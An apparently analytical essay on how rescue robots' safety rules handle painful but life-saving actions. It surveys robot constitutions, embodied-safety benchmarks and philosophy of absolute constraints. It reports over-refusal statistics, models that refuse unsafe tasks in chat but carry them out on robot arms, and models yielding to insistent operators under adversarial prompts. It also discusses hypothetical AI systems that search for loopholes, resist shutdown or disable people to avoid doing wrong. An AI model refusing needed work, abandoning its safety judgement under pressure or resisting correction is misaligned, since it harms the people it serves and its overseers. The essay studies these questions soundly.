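Suppose there are sixteen possible goals. One is to stay in the building, and the other fifteen require the person to be alive and able to walk once the leg has healed. If the robot leaves the person there, they can attain the first goal for certain and each of the others with probability 0.1. The squared probabilities sum to 1 + 15 × 0.01, or 1.15, which gives 0.2 bits. If the robot drags the person out, they lose the first goal but can attain each of the others with probability 0.97, which gives 3.8 bits, so the robot drags them out.

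Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms and leave empirical tests to a companion paper. They also assume that the robot already has a model of the world, so they don't solve the problem of predicting how being dragged will affect a particular person.

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to form no beliefs about which goals a person has, because people's goals change and are hard to identify. The robot therefore considers the same sixteen possible goals for a man who says he won't leave without his wife as for someone who says nothing. They expect a robot with their objective to follow orders, presumably because people can achieve more when robots do what they ask. But if the robot obeys the man and leaves him there, he will probably never achieve anything else, so the formula favours dragging him out whatever he says.

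## Writing the exception in words for a language model

A language model can at least take account of what the man says about his wife, and a designer can give it rules in the same language. This is a recent change. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building in Asimov's laws because the laws were in English, asking "how the heck do you program that?"

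Researchers increasingly use a vision-language model, which takes in text and camera images and produces text, to make a robot's high-level decisions. Other software turns that text into movement. The designer adds a rule by typing it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The designer doesn't have to define "injure" in code, because the model draws on a meaning learned from the human writing in its training data, but still has to find out how the model applies the rule.

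### Checking an instruction against a constitution

A set of such rules is called a robot constitution. Sermanet and colleagues test one by giving a model the constitution, an image of the scene, a short description of the context and an instruction. The model outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution, along with a reason, the relevant rule and a suggested fix. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified this as a violation, cited a rule about fire and electrical hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first.

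In a rescue, the image might show a person on the floor of a smoky room, with an instruction to drag them to the door by the ankles. If the constitution contains only the injury clause and the model counts pain as injury, the model finds a violation and the robot leaves the person there. The suggested fix could help if the model proposes pulling them by the shoulders instead, but a strict ban on pain would forbid that too.

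The check also misses harm through inaction, because it examines only instructions and a robot needs no instruction to stand still. It can block an instruction to drag a person but can't require the robot to drag them, so Asimov's inaction clause has no effect. To give it some effect, the designer would have to submit "leave the person where they are" as a second instruction. Under the full First Law, the model should then find that both instructions violate the constitution.

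A robot might break the tie by comparing violation scores for dragging and leaving. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues calculated such a score from the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false". Cutting a banana scored 0 per cent and using the knife on a hand scored 92 per cent. But the score measures how sure the model is that an instruction breaks a rule, not how serious the breach would be. Dragging is sure to hurt, while a person left in the building might still escape, so dragging could get the worse score.

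### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of test questions, from two main sources. One is a national database of injuries treated in the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. They took 338,265 cases from 2023 and used Gemini to write scenes leading up to an injury, with actions that would make it more or less likely. In a typical scene, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to do without the guard.

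The other material is video of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini takes a harmless frame and proposes an edit that would make the scene dangerous, and an image generator makes the edit. Gemini then writes contexts and instructions for the new picture, along with rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. One edit put a chainsaw on a table and led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. A program merges thousands of such rules into a constitution, adding a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule raises no ethical conflict.

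People voted on whether each instruction in a sample was undesirable. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's alignment rate, the share of its answers that match those votes, with several constitutions. The adversarial prompt instructs the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution, so any remaining accuracy should come from the constitution.

| Constitution | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt | Average |
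|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The constitution with the highest average, 84.3 per cent, is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues admit that a text this long is hard for people to review and slow for a robot to process. Five rounds of automatic amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

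A working rescue robot should be running under something like the ordinary prompt, where the constitutions differ much less. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, only 1.4 points below the novel-length one. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that this reflects the good sense of the underlying model more than the rule. Even without a constitution, the model scored 83.6 per cent, although it answered a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Read literally, "Do no harm" is close to the ban that Calo objected to, yet it did almost as well as anything else. A designer therefore can't tell from a high score whether a constitution permits a painful rescue.

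### How the First Law acquires an exception

A language model writes the amendments too. Given a rule, it invents a situation in which following the rule would go wrong, then rewrites the rule to handle that situation. It repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds.

Sermanet and colleagues illustrate this with both clauses of Asimov's First Law as the starting rule. In the invented situation, a patient needs surgery to survive, and a robot that obeys the law strictly may refuse to operate because it "may not injure a human being". The amendment adds an exception, beginning with "unless" and based on the aim of minimising harm, that allows the robot to operate.

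This is close to Calo's case, since the patient who is injured also benefits. A robot told to minimise harm would also drag someone out of a fire and, if necessary, break a trapped arm to do it, because that injury, like surgery, is a means of saving the person. But that instruction alone would let the robot hurt one person to spare several others, or operate on a patient who has refused. More rounds of amendment might deal with these cases, though Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules tended to be general and wordy.

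Amending the Three Laws also lowered their score, mostly under the adversarial prompt. This is probably because minimising harm takes more judgement than obeying a ban, and the adversarial prompt corrupts the model's judgement. If so, a broad exception makes the robot depend more on the quality of the model that applies it.

### The amendment that closed a self-defence exception

A companion project applied the same method to fiction. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had Gemini recall decisions that robots and AI systems made in 824 films, television series, novels and science books, and write alternatives to those decisions. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Three people labelled the 264 answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including "Runaround".

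The results cover the 189 answers on which all the raters agreed. The machines in the stories made the choice people wanted only 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini agreed with people on 79.4 per cent of the answers without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best one. Three raters is a small number, and the answers they all agreed on were probably the easy ones.

A single amendment raised the score of Asimov's own laws from 91.0 to 95.8 per cent. Under the adversarial prompt, however, it lowered their score from 70.9 to 45.0 per cent. This fits the explanation that the amended laws rely more heavily on the model's judgement.

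Another series of amendments began with a rule that Gemini had derived from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Karel Čapek play that introduced the word "robot": "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." In this version of the process, the model lists ethical problems with a rule and then repairs them. By the fifth amendment, it had identified self-defence as a loophole and forbidden it "if it poses any risk of harm to a human". This left little of the exception, since almost any way of fighting off a person carries some risk to them. That seems right for self-defence, and it agrees with Asimov, who ranked a robot's survival below human safety.

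The same amendment would defeat the purpose of a rescue exception. Suppose the rule is that a robot must not injure a person unless it is saving them from a greater danger. A model asked to find ethical problems with this rule could reasonably object that the robot might exaggerate the danger. A good amendment would require evidence of the danger, such as visible smoke. But if the model copied the self-defence amendment, the robot could rescue people only when the rescue posed no risk of harm to them. Dragging someone to safety would never qualify, because even a careful grip can bruise. The robot would behave as if all injury were banned, even though its constitution still appeared to contain an exception.

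This is a guess, and the surgery example shows that amendment can also loosen a rule. The result may depend on whether the model first generates an example of a patient the rule would fail or of a robot that would abuse the exception. A designer could guard against both errors by running a fixed set of cases after every round and rejecting any amendment under which the robot would leave the person in the fire or drag the person at the roadside. Sermanet and colleagues likewise want numerical checks on amendments, because some made constitutions worse. They also want humans to review amendments before any robot uses them.

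### Responses between obeying and refusing

A true-or-false check is too crude for most rescues, in which the robot should do roughly what someone asked but do it differently. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, test whether models can choose among six responses:

- Proceed: the task is safe as it stands.
- Refuse: the goal itself is harmful.
- Clarify: the robot needs more information before it starts.
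- Constrain: the task is acceptable, but only with explicit precautions.
- Recover: something has gone wrong without irreversible harm, and the robot can put it right.
- Escalate: the robot can't handle the situation safely and needs a human.

Constraining suits the fire and spine cases, because the robot should drag the person by the shoulders while supporting the head. In the roadside case it should escalate by calling an ambulance. Escalating is dangerous in a fire if it means waiting, because the fire keeps doing damage until a human arrives. Cui and colleagues treat continuing damage as a reason for human intervention, which makes sense when a robot has knocked something over. In a fire, the robot should call for help and drag the person at the same time, but the benchmark's expected answer is a single response.

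The benchmark has 1,632 tasks, each using either a single image or a sequence of images from artificially generated video. To get full marks, a model has to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best of sixteen models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got full marks on 56.1 per cent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 per cent of the sequence tasks.

Models often got the practical details wrong. In sequences that called for precautions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling 27.1 per cent of the time even after choosing the right response and identifying the risk. A rescue robot making the same mistake would notice a broken leg, decide to be careful and then pull on the leg. The marking is also lenient for judging rescues, since a model needs to name only half of the precautions on the reference list, which may not be enough for someone with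 an injured neck.

### From chat to robot arms

A model that gives the right answer in text may not act on it. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven current models five unsafe instructions, a test they call RoboHarm. One instruction was to put a can on a burner, and the can held compressed air. When users asked for directions in text, the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, refusals fell to 18–25 per cent, depending on the method of control. Telling the models what the objects were did not restore the refusals.

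On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18 per cent of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers. Three of them also controlled the joints directly, and refused 41 per cent of 252 trials. Models complied with the burner instruction in 174 runs without once mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raised these dangers in text. A rescue robot with this fault could correctly describe the risks of moving a fracture in conversation but ignore them while pulling.

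Models sometimes refused because they were unsure what they were seeing. One task involved a knife and a doll, and in 35 of the 69 cases where a model refused before moving, it refused because the doll might have been a real infant. In thick smoke, a model could be just as unsure whether it was looking at a person or a heap of clothes. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task and ran few trials of each combination, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

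Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, got a more mixed result from eleven tasks in which the instruction sounds harmless but the scene makes it dangerous. In one, a robot has to clear away a knife, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task comes in six versions, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and every version includes the information that reveals the danger. Across six models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator. Three models whose developers publish their parameters accounted for the whole increase. The other three, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable change.

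Sun and colleagues, by contrast, saw refusals fall in every model they tested, including several from the same two companies. The experiments are hard to compare because one measured refusals and the other measured unsafe actions, and because Alt's models called ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place" instead of steering a gripper. Both experiments give a designer good reason to test a rescue rule on the robot itself.

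Alt found that in 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. So a robot might recite its rescue exception correctly and still not follow it. But these results concern models that did something harmful, and they don't show whether a model would hold back from something painful but necessary.

### Over-refusal and the missing test

Over-refusal means refusing an acceptable action because it resembles a harmful one. Cui and colleagues measured how often a model failed to proceed with a task that was safe as it stood, which is slightly broader because it includes needless questions and precautions as well as refusals. The six commercial models failed to proceed in 26.3 to 75.4 per cent of such tasks. Safety training can make the problem worse. After training on 40,000 examples, a small model raised its share of fully correct decisions on sequences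 from 13.1 to 27.4 per cent, but it also handed a human 55.6 per cent of the problems it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1 per cent.

Alt included harmless versions of every task, for example with a wooden spoon in place of the knife. Under continuous control, the two OpenAI models left 20 and 28 per cent of these harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for the other four models. Some tasks went unfinished because a movement failed. The OpenAI models were also the safest on the dangerous versions, but they declined or stopped to ask 84 per cent of the time even when there was a safe way to do the task.

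Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, found a similar trade-off in a simulation where a robot can obey, refuse, ask a question or suggest an alternative. Methods that made the robot safer also made it more likely to be too cautious. One of them prevents the robot from obeying whenever the risk is high. In a burning building, that rule could stop the robot from dragging a person out before it had compared doing so with leaving them there. People who rated the robot's replies most trusted refusals that came with an alternative. Such a reply would suit the roadside case, where the robot could refuse to move the casualty but say that it has called an ambulance and will stay.

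RoboHarm, SayDo and ASIMOV all measure needless caution about harmless or avoidable things. None of RoboHarm's five tasks or SayDo's eleven requires a robot to hurt someone to save them. ASIMOV has almost three million instructions, so it may contain a painful rescue, but the closest example discussed in its paper is the surgery. Alt designed the dangerous version of each SayDo task so that the only safe response is to decline and tell a person, but in the fire case, declining is the most dangerous thing the robot can do.

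The missing test would be easy to write. To make ASIMOV's questions harder, Sermanet and colleagues had a model add a statement to the scene that reverses the correct answer. Dragging a man with a broken leg across a floor is undesirable, but it becomes desirable if the building is on fire, and undesirable again if the sprinklers have already put the fire out. Running the same items in chat and on a simulated robot, as Alt did, would show whether a model that labels the rescue desirable in chat also carries it out.

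### Three draft wordings

The wordings below apply a literal reading to the five cases. This is analysis, not experiment, and a real model might behave differently.

- Flat ban: "Never injure a person or cause them pain."
- Ban on net harm: "Never do anything that will probably leave a person worse off than if you had done nothing."
- Ban with a named exception: "Never injure a person or cause them pain, unless they are in immediate danger of death or serious injury, your action will probably save them, it will do less harm than the danger would, and nothing gentler would work in time. In that case you must act, as gently as you can, and call for medical help. If the person understands the danger and tells you to leave them, do not move them, but help in any other way they allow."

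The long wording puts the ranked rules for emergency and refusal into ordinary prose.

| Case | Flat ban | Ban on net harm | Ban with a named exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Leave | May drag | Must drag |
| Spine | Leave | May drag | Must drag, protecting the neck |
| Roadside | Wait | Wait | Wait and call an ambulance |
| Trapped limb | Leave | May break or cut | Must break or cut, but only as a last resort |
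| Refusal | Leave | May drag | Don't drag, but help in other ways |

The ban on net harm never requires a rescue, because a robot that does nothing can't leave anyone worse off than if it had done nothing. It also allows rescues that do needless harm. Suppose a fire is five minutes away and the robot could free a person's trapped arm with a jack in two. Cutting off the arm would still leave the person better off than doing nothing, so the rule allows it. The designer could instead have the rule compare what the robot does with the best thing it could have done. That would forbid both the needless amputation and standing by, but the robot would then break the rule whenever it did less than the best it could for anyone nearby.

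In the refusal case, the result depends on how the model interprets "worse off". Most people would say that dying leaves someone worse off, so the robot may drag the person out. A model that counts being moved by force as a serious harm might reach the opposite conclusion, and the wording doesn't specify which interpretation to use.

The named exception handles all five cases, but only if the model judges "immediate danger" and "understands" correctly. In the roadside case, a model might expect the car to explode because cars in fiction often do. Adding a few examples of evidence of danger, such as flames, thickening smoke or rising water, should help. The list need not be complete, because a language model, unlike a logic program with a fixed list, can extend it to cases such as a collapsing ceiling.

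Alt's results suggest a further precaution when a person refuses rescue. Models that had declined a dangerous task later gave in to an insistent operator in 22 per cent of cases under continuous control and 10 per cent in chat. Alt recommends that an override count only if it includes something like an explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard. In a rescue, "I'm fine, leave me" would not be enough, while "I know the fire will kill me" would be much stronger evidence that the person understands the danger. Applying the recommendation to rescues remains untested, because Alt's tasks don't cover people who are entitled to accept a risk to themselves.

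Other rules in the constitution can also conflict with the exception. One set of 64 rules that Sermanet and colleagues generated requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", which an unconscious person can't give, and to consult a supervisor in unfamiliar situations. Another generated rule forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which could keep the robot out of the room. Each of these rules makes sense in some setting, but a designer would have to state that the rescue exception overrides them.

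The flat ban might work better in practice than in the table. The good score of "Do no harm" suggests that models already apply short bans with some common sense, so a model might drag the person out of the fire despite the ban. But a designer can't rely on this, because in the live demonstration the model once objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that its constitution protected fragile items. And if the robot does carry out the rescue, it has set its rule aside, and the designer can't predict from the wording when it will do so again.

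## The case for a rule without exceptions

In the fire, spine and trapped-limb cases, a robot under a flat ban on causing injury or pain would leave people to burn. An engineer might still choose the ban, because an exception that lets the robot save those people also gives it new ways to hurt someone by mistake.

### What a flat ban has in its favour

An inspector can test an absolute ban with instruments. If the robot must never pull on a person with more than a set force, the maker can put that limit in the motor controller, where no plan or prompt can change it, and the inspector can check it with a gauge. An exception for fires is harder to check, because whether the robot may pull with 200 newtons then depends on its assessment of the room. The proofs about the consequence engine left such assessments unchecked too, because they assumed its predictions were correct.

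An exception also gives a dishonest user a situation to fake. If the robot may drag people out of burning buildings, someone who wants a woman removed from her flat can claim that there is a fire, play a recording of an alarm or switch on a fog machine. Under a flat ban, these tricks are useless because the robot may not drag her out in any situation. A language model may still give way to an insistent user, as some did in Alt's trials, but the user has to get it to abandon its rule rather than just mislead it about the facts.

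The ban is also safer when the robot misjudges the danger. In *Beyond Asimov*, a blog post from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, the roboticist Robin Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was only avoiding heat sources, and people are warm. A sensor that crude could also mistake a hot engine for a fire. If the rule had an exception for painful rescues, the robot might then drag someone with a broken neck out of a car that was never going to burn. A flat ban would prevent that injury. However, the ban doesn't protect people the robot fails to notice, because the robot may still run into them.

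Finally, the ban does less harm where people can do the rescuing. A robot in a hospital can raise the alarm, unlock doors, light the way out and tell the staff where the casualty is, all without touching anyone. This is a good reason to allow no exception for robots that work among trained people, but the argument is weak for a robot in the home of someone who lives alone, or in a room that firefighters can't enter.

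### Barrington's argument for absolute constraints

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good they would do. His examples are mostly catastrophes such as mass killing.

He first argues that if an AI system sets out to kill millions of innocent people, either its makers want this or the system is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as they want. Misalignment is far more likely, so a ban on such killing should improve the system's behaviour.

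How strongly a harmful act suggests misalignment depends on how likely people are to want it, as some invented numbers show. If one system in a thousand is misaligned in a way that makes it attempt a killing, and there is one chance in a billion that its makers would want that killing, a system that attempts it is a million times more likely to be misaligned than right. People often want painful rescues, however. If people would want a robot to drag someone painfully to safety in one emergency out of ten, and one robot in a thousand has a fault that makes it drag people needlessly, a robot that starts dragging someone is about a hundred times more likely to be right than faulty.

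Barrington next considers systems that correctly calculate that something terrible would produce more value. A system built to maximise wellbeing might try to replace humans with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its designers could teach it that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, but if that is false, the system may find evidence against it or draw other false conclusions from it. A duty not to replace humans avoids this, because the system can keep accurate beliefs about value without acting on them. Similarly, a designer who wants a rescue robot to be reluctant to cause pain shouldn't teach it that pain is worse than death, since it might then withhold painful treatment that would save a life.

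A constraint also makes learning safer. Systems that learn by trial and error have to try actions that may turn out badly, and some actions are too dangerous to try even once. This argument seems right for robots that handle people, since no robot should learn by experiment how hard it can pull on an injured arm. But it supports only a ban on experimenting with casualties. A robot could learn to drag people by practicing on weighted dummies before it attempts a rescue.

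Lastly, Barrington thinks constraints would help people correct or shut down an AI system. The system may prefer to stay on, but it has a duty not to interfere with the off switch and to comply when someone presses it. A rescue robot could have those duties and still be allowed to drag people out of fires.

Barrington suggests a design in which a "maximiser" proposes actions and a separate "vetoer" blocks those that carry too great a risk of breaking a duty. Since the maximiser can act only through the vetoer, it learns to stop proposing actions that would be blocked. An inspector could concentrate on the vetoer, so the design keeps some of the flat ban's advantage. But Barrington warns that the system will search for loopholes, so the duties need precise wording. A ban on killing, for example, might lead it to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. The falling weight in "Little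 Lost Robot" is a similar loophole.

### A ban on any risk forbids nearly every touch

Absolute rules are clearest when the agent knows what its action will do, and a rescuer almost never does. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this problem prominent with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting him will stop it, but nobody can be sure whether he is doing it on purpose, and if he isn't, shooting him kills an innocent man. The difficulty is deciding how sure the shooter must be that the skier is acting on purpose before an absolute ban on killing the innocent stops applying.

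Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and finds trouble with each.

- The ban covers any action with some chance of breaking the rule. Almost every action has some chance of this. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* discusses the risk that one person's toast starts a fire that kills another. A robot under this ban couldn't hand someone a cup of tea or help them out of a chair.
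- The ban covers only actions that are certain to break the rule. Since almost nothing is certain, the ban would almost never apply. Even a punch might miss.
- The ban covers actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. This permits tea and forbids punches, but it can permit two actions separately and forbid them together.

Suppose the rule forbids any course of action with more than a 5 per cent chance of paralysing someone. Two people are lying in a burning room, and dragging either one out carries a 3 per cent risk of paralysing that person. If the risks are independent, dragging both out carries a 5.9 per cent chance of paralysing at least one of them. The robot may therefore rescue either person but not both, although the second rescue is no more dangerous than the first.

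Barrington's answer is to give each breach of a duty a "deontic weight", which measures how strongly the duty counts against it, multiply this by the probability of the breach, and round the result to the nearest multiple of some number. His system then chooses between options with equal rounded weights by their expected value. This permits people to drive to the supermarket despite the small risk of killing someone.

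Suppose paralysing someone has a weight of −1, pain has no weight and the robot rounds to the nearest 0.1. In the fire example, dragging the person out carries a 3 per cent risk of paralysis, so its expected weight is −0.03, which rounds to zero. The robot then chooses by value and drags the person out. In the spine case, the risk is 26 per cent, and −0.26 rounds to −0.3. If the robot has no duty to save lives, leaving the person has a weight of zero, so it leaves them to burn. Barrington's kind of absolutism can therefore permit the rescue that Calo described, but only if the designer gives pain little or no weight and rounds coarsely enough.

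Rounding also gives a robot a reason to divide up its actions. Ten tugs, each with a 3 per cent risk, carry a 26 per cent risk overall, yet the risk of each tug rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. But a robot that did this might pull someone halfway to the door and then stop, because the risk of the next tug would no longer round to zero.

Better information can make such a robot do worse. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest whole number, it treats a 26 per cent risk of paralysis as zero and may drag the person to safety. But if a scan then shows that dragging them is certain to paralyse them, the ban applies and the robot leaves them to die. Barrington accepts a similar result for a man named Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but none to save lives. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If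 the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills Amber and not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If it isn't next, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie shouldn't pull in either situation if he knows which one he is in, but he should if he doesn't know. Barrington replies that a 1 per cent risk is too small for the duty to forbid, while the chance of preventing many deaths still counts. That position may be consistent, but a designer would not want a robot that stops helping people once it learns enough about their injuries.

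An absolute rule may also fail to distinguish a gentle rescue from a rough one. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a doctor with three medicines for an otherwise fatal disease. Each cures it but may cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of one is infinitely bad too, so all three medicines rank equally. Building on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk*, Smith outlines a theory that ignores negligible risks and scores different kinds of value separately. A robot following this theory could serve tea despite the tiny risk of injury, but few people would call a 3 per cent risk of paralysis negligible.

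Thresholds also look arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 28 per cent should be forbidden when 27 per cent is allowed. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle about choice. He imagines having tickets for a big game when he may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a real promise counts as better than any pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any loss. If the probability that he promised is p, painting has probability p of turning out better than going to the game without breaking a promise. That is the best outcome the game can have, and its probability is 1 − p. Once p reaches 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so he should paint.

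Tarsney's result gives absolutists a threshold that isn't arbitrary. Applied to a robot's duty not to injure, it might allow the 26 per cent risk in the spine case. But the threshold is 50 per cent only in his simplest case, and a rule that lets the robot weigh benefits when the risk is below a threshold is no longer the flat ban that an inspector could check with a gauge.

### D'Alessandro's doubts about rules and safety

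D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, questions whether giving an AI system moral rules would make it safe. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge actions by duties and permissions rather than mainly by results. Many of its modern defenders don't treat its rules as absolute, but say that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for helping. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but perhaps permissible to kill one to save a million.

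D'Alessandro points out that this apparent caution can favour doing nothing. He describes an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Many everyday actions slightly alter when people conceive children, and therefore who is born. Those people will suffer harm and cause it. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits count for much less than harms, the best course is to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to theories that weigh harms this way, and D'Alessandro thinks there is a good reply. But an AI system might not find that reply, and it might lack the common sense that stops people from acting on a strange conclusion.

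He mainly worries that a powerful system might act drastically to avoid doing wrong itself. If it expects people to use it for something it considers wrong, it might disable them first. A smaller example is a rescue robot that expects orders to carry out painful rescues and wrecks its own arms beforehand. It would never injure anyone, but it would also be unable to rescue people from a fire.

D'Alessandro nevertheless thinks safety should come before morality when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that safety measures are usually reversible, while human extinction is not. For example, people can restart an AI system that they shut down unnecessarily. In a fire, though, this reason favours the rescue, because letting someone burn to death is irreversible.

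He also considers weakening the asymmetry, for example by giving a harm only twice the weight of an equal benefit. He objects that the closer the weights get, the more the theory resembles simply maximising good results. That is a problem for someone who wants to preserve deontology. A robot's designer may not care whether the theory counts as deontological, but still has to choose the weights.

### The cost of false alarms

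The numerical example used to compare rescues can show how those weights affect a robot that isn't sure whether there is a fire. Leaving the person is worth 0.1 if there is a fire and 1 if there isn't. Dragging them is worth 0.9335 either way, because the pain and the 3 per cent risk of paralysis are the same. If q is the probability of fire, leaving is worth

0.1q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q

and dragging is better when 0.9335 is greater than this, which means when q is above 0.0665/0.9, or about 7 per cent. Failing to drag someone out of a real fire costs 0.8335, while a needless drag costs 0.0665. The robot should therefore accept about twelve false alarms for every real fire.

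Harm aversion, λ, raises this threshold. At λ = 1, harm counts twice as much as benefit, which is the weighting D'Alessandro considers. If leaving is the default, the expected harm of dragging is 0.0665 × (1 − 0.9q). At λ = 10, dragging is better only when q is above 49 per cent. The table gives the threshold for two levels of risk to the spine.

| Harm aversion (λ) | 3% risk of paralysis | 26% risk of paralysis |
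|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 21% |
| 1 | 14% | 36% |
| 10 | 49% | 81% |
| 100 | 98% | Never drags |

A flat ban would give "never drags" in every row. In the fire example, any λ above about 125 has the same effect. So a designer who chooses the ban to avoid setting weights has in practice set a very high weight.

Suppose robots with λ = 10 come across 1,000 injured people, each with a 45 per cent chance of being in a fire. The robots leave them all, and about 405 die. If the robots had dragged them all out, about 30 people would have been paralysed and the rest would have been in pain for a while. Few people would choose λ = 10 after seeing those totals, although a designer might well pick it because it looks moderate.

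Even with λ at zero, someone has chosen the values. At the 7 per cent threshold, pain accounts for almost three-quarters of the harm from dragging people, because nearly everyone suffers it. Setting pain at 0.95 makes twenty painful drags as bad as one death. At 0.99, it would take a hundred, and the threshold would fall to 3 per cent.

No sensor can measure these weights, and the people who set them may not bear the consequences. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits from people its robots injure, but not from the families of people they leave behind, has a reason to set λ high. The person on the floor would probably want it low. Fire services, regulators and the public should be able to see the choice, and a threshold such as "this robot moves an injured person if it estimates the chance of fire at 7 per cent or more" is easier to discuss than λ.

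By the same calculation, the flat ban is better when nearly all alarms are false. Suppose one injured person in a thousand is in a fire, and a smoke sensor detects 95 per cent of fires but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of other cases. Among 100,000 injured people, there would be 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the chance of fire after an alarm is only 1.9 per cent. A robot that dragged someone after every alarm would save about 86 lives and paralyse about 150 people who were in no danger. On the values used here, never dragging anyone would be better. If the robot also needed an alarm from a heat sensor with the same error rates, and the two sensors' mistakes were independent, the chance of fire would rise to 27 per cent and the exception would be worth having. In practice, the mistakes might not be independent, because steam from a burst radiator might set off both sensors.

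### How an exception can grow

An exception for actions that do more good than harm would apply to more than rescues from fire. Suppose a lifelong smoker's care robot calculates that taking his cigarettes by force would bruise his wrist but add years to his life. If the rule is to cause no net harm, the robot may take them. It may also lock him in on an icy morning or hold him down for an injection he doesn't want. Each of these actions follows from the same calculation as the rescue, and a robot that predicts consequences better will find more chances to act this way.

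Asimov took the idea further in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Machines that manage the world economy conclude that humanity would suffer if they lost control, so they slightly damage the careers of people who oppose them. Susan Calvin works out that they are following the First Law, with "humanity" in place of "a human being".

Three limits would hold back most of this growth.

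- The person whom the robot hurts must be the person it saves. This rules out the machines' treatment of their opponents, but not taking the man's cigarettes.
- The danger must be immediate. Smoking may kill the man in twenty years, which leaves plenty of time for him to decide and for his doctor to argue with him. A useful test is whether the serious harm will probably happen before any person could step in.
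- No gentler way must exist. If the robot can put out the fire, lift the beam or persuade the person to walk, it may not use a painful method.

The separate rule about refusals is still necessary, because a competent person who refuses to leave a burning building meets all three limits. The limits also prevent a robot from moving the man with the broken hip out of the doorway to help someone else, since it may hurt only the person it saves. That restriction seems acceptable for now, because people would find it hard to trust a robot that might injure them for someone else's benefit.

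Someone can still misuse the exception by faking an emergency. The robot should rely on what it detects itself, such as smoke and rising heat, and treat a spoken claim of fire only as a reason to look. Checking for heat would help it distinguish a fire from a fog machine. The maker could also have the robot call the fire service whenever it uses the exception, which would discourage anyone who didn't want witnesses.

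A strict rule can also fail, because people remove rules that get in their way, as they did with the inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot". If a care robot froze whenever turning a patient might hurt them, nurses would soon ask for a way to switch the ban off, and they might leave it off. A narrow exception could protect people better than a ban that staff routinely disable.

### Murphy and Woods's alternative

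In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed replacing Asimov's laws with three that place more responsibility on people:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and keeps the other two laws.

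In 2009, Murphy and Woods objected that Asimov makes the robot the responsible party. Legally a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to supervise it. Murphy and Woods also doubted that robots could reliably recognise people or interpret a scene. Robots have since improved a great deal at both, but their objection about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the robot is.

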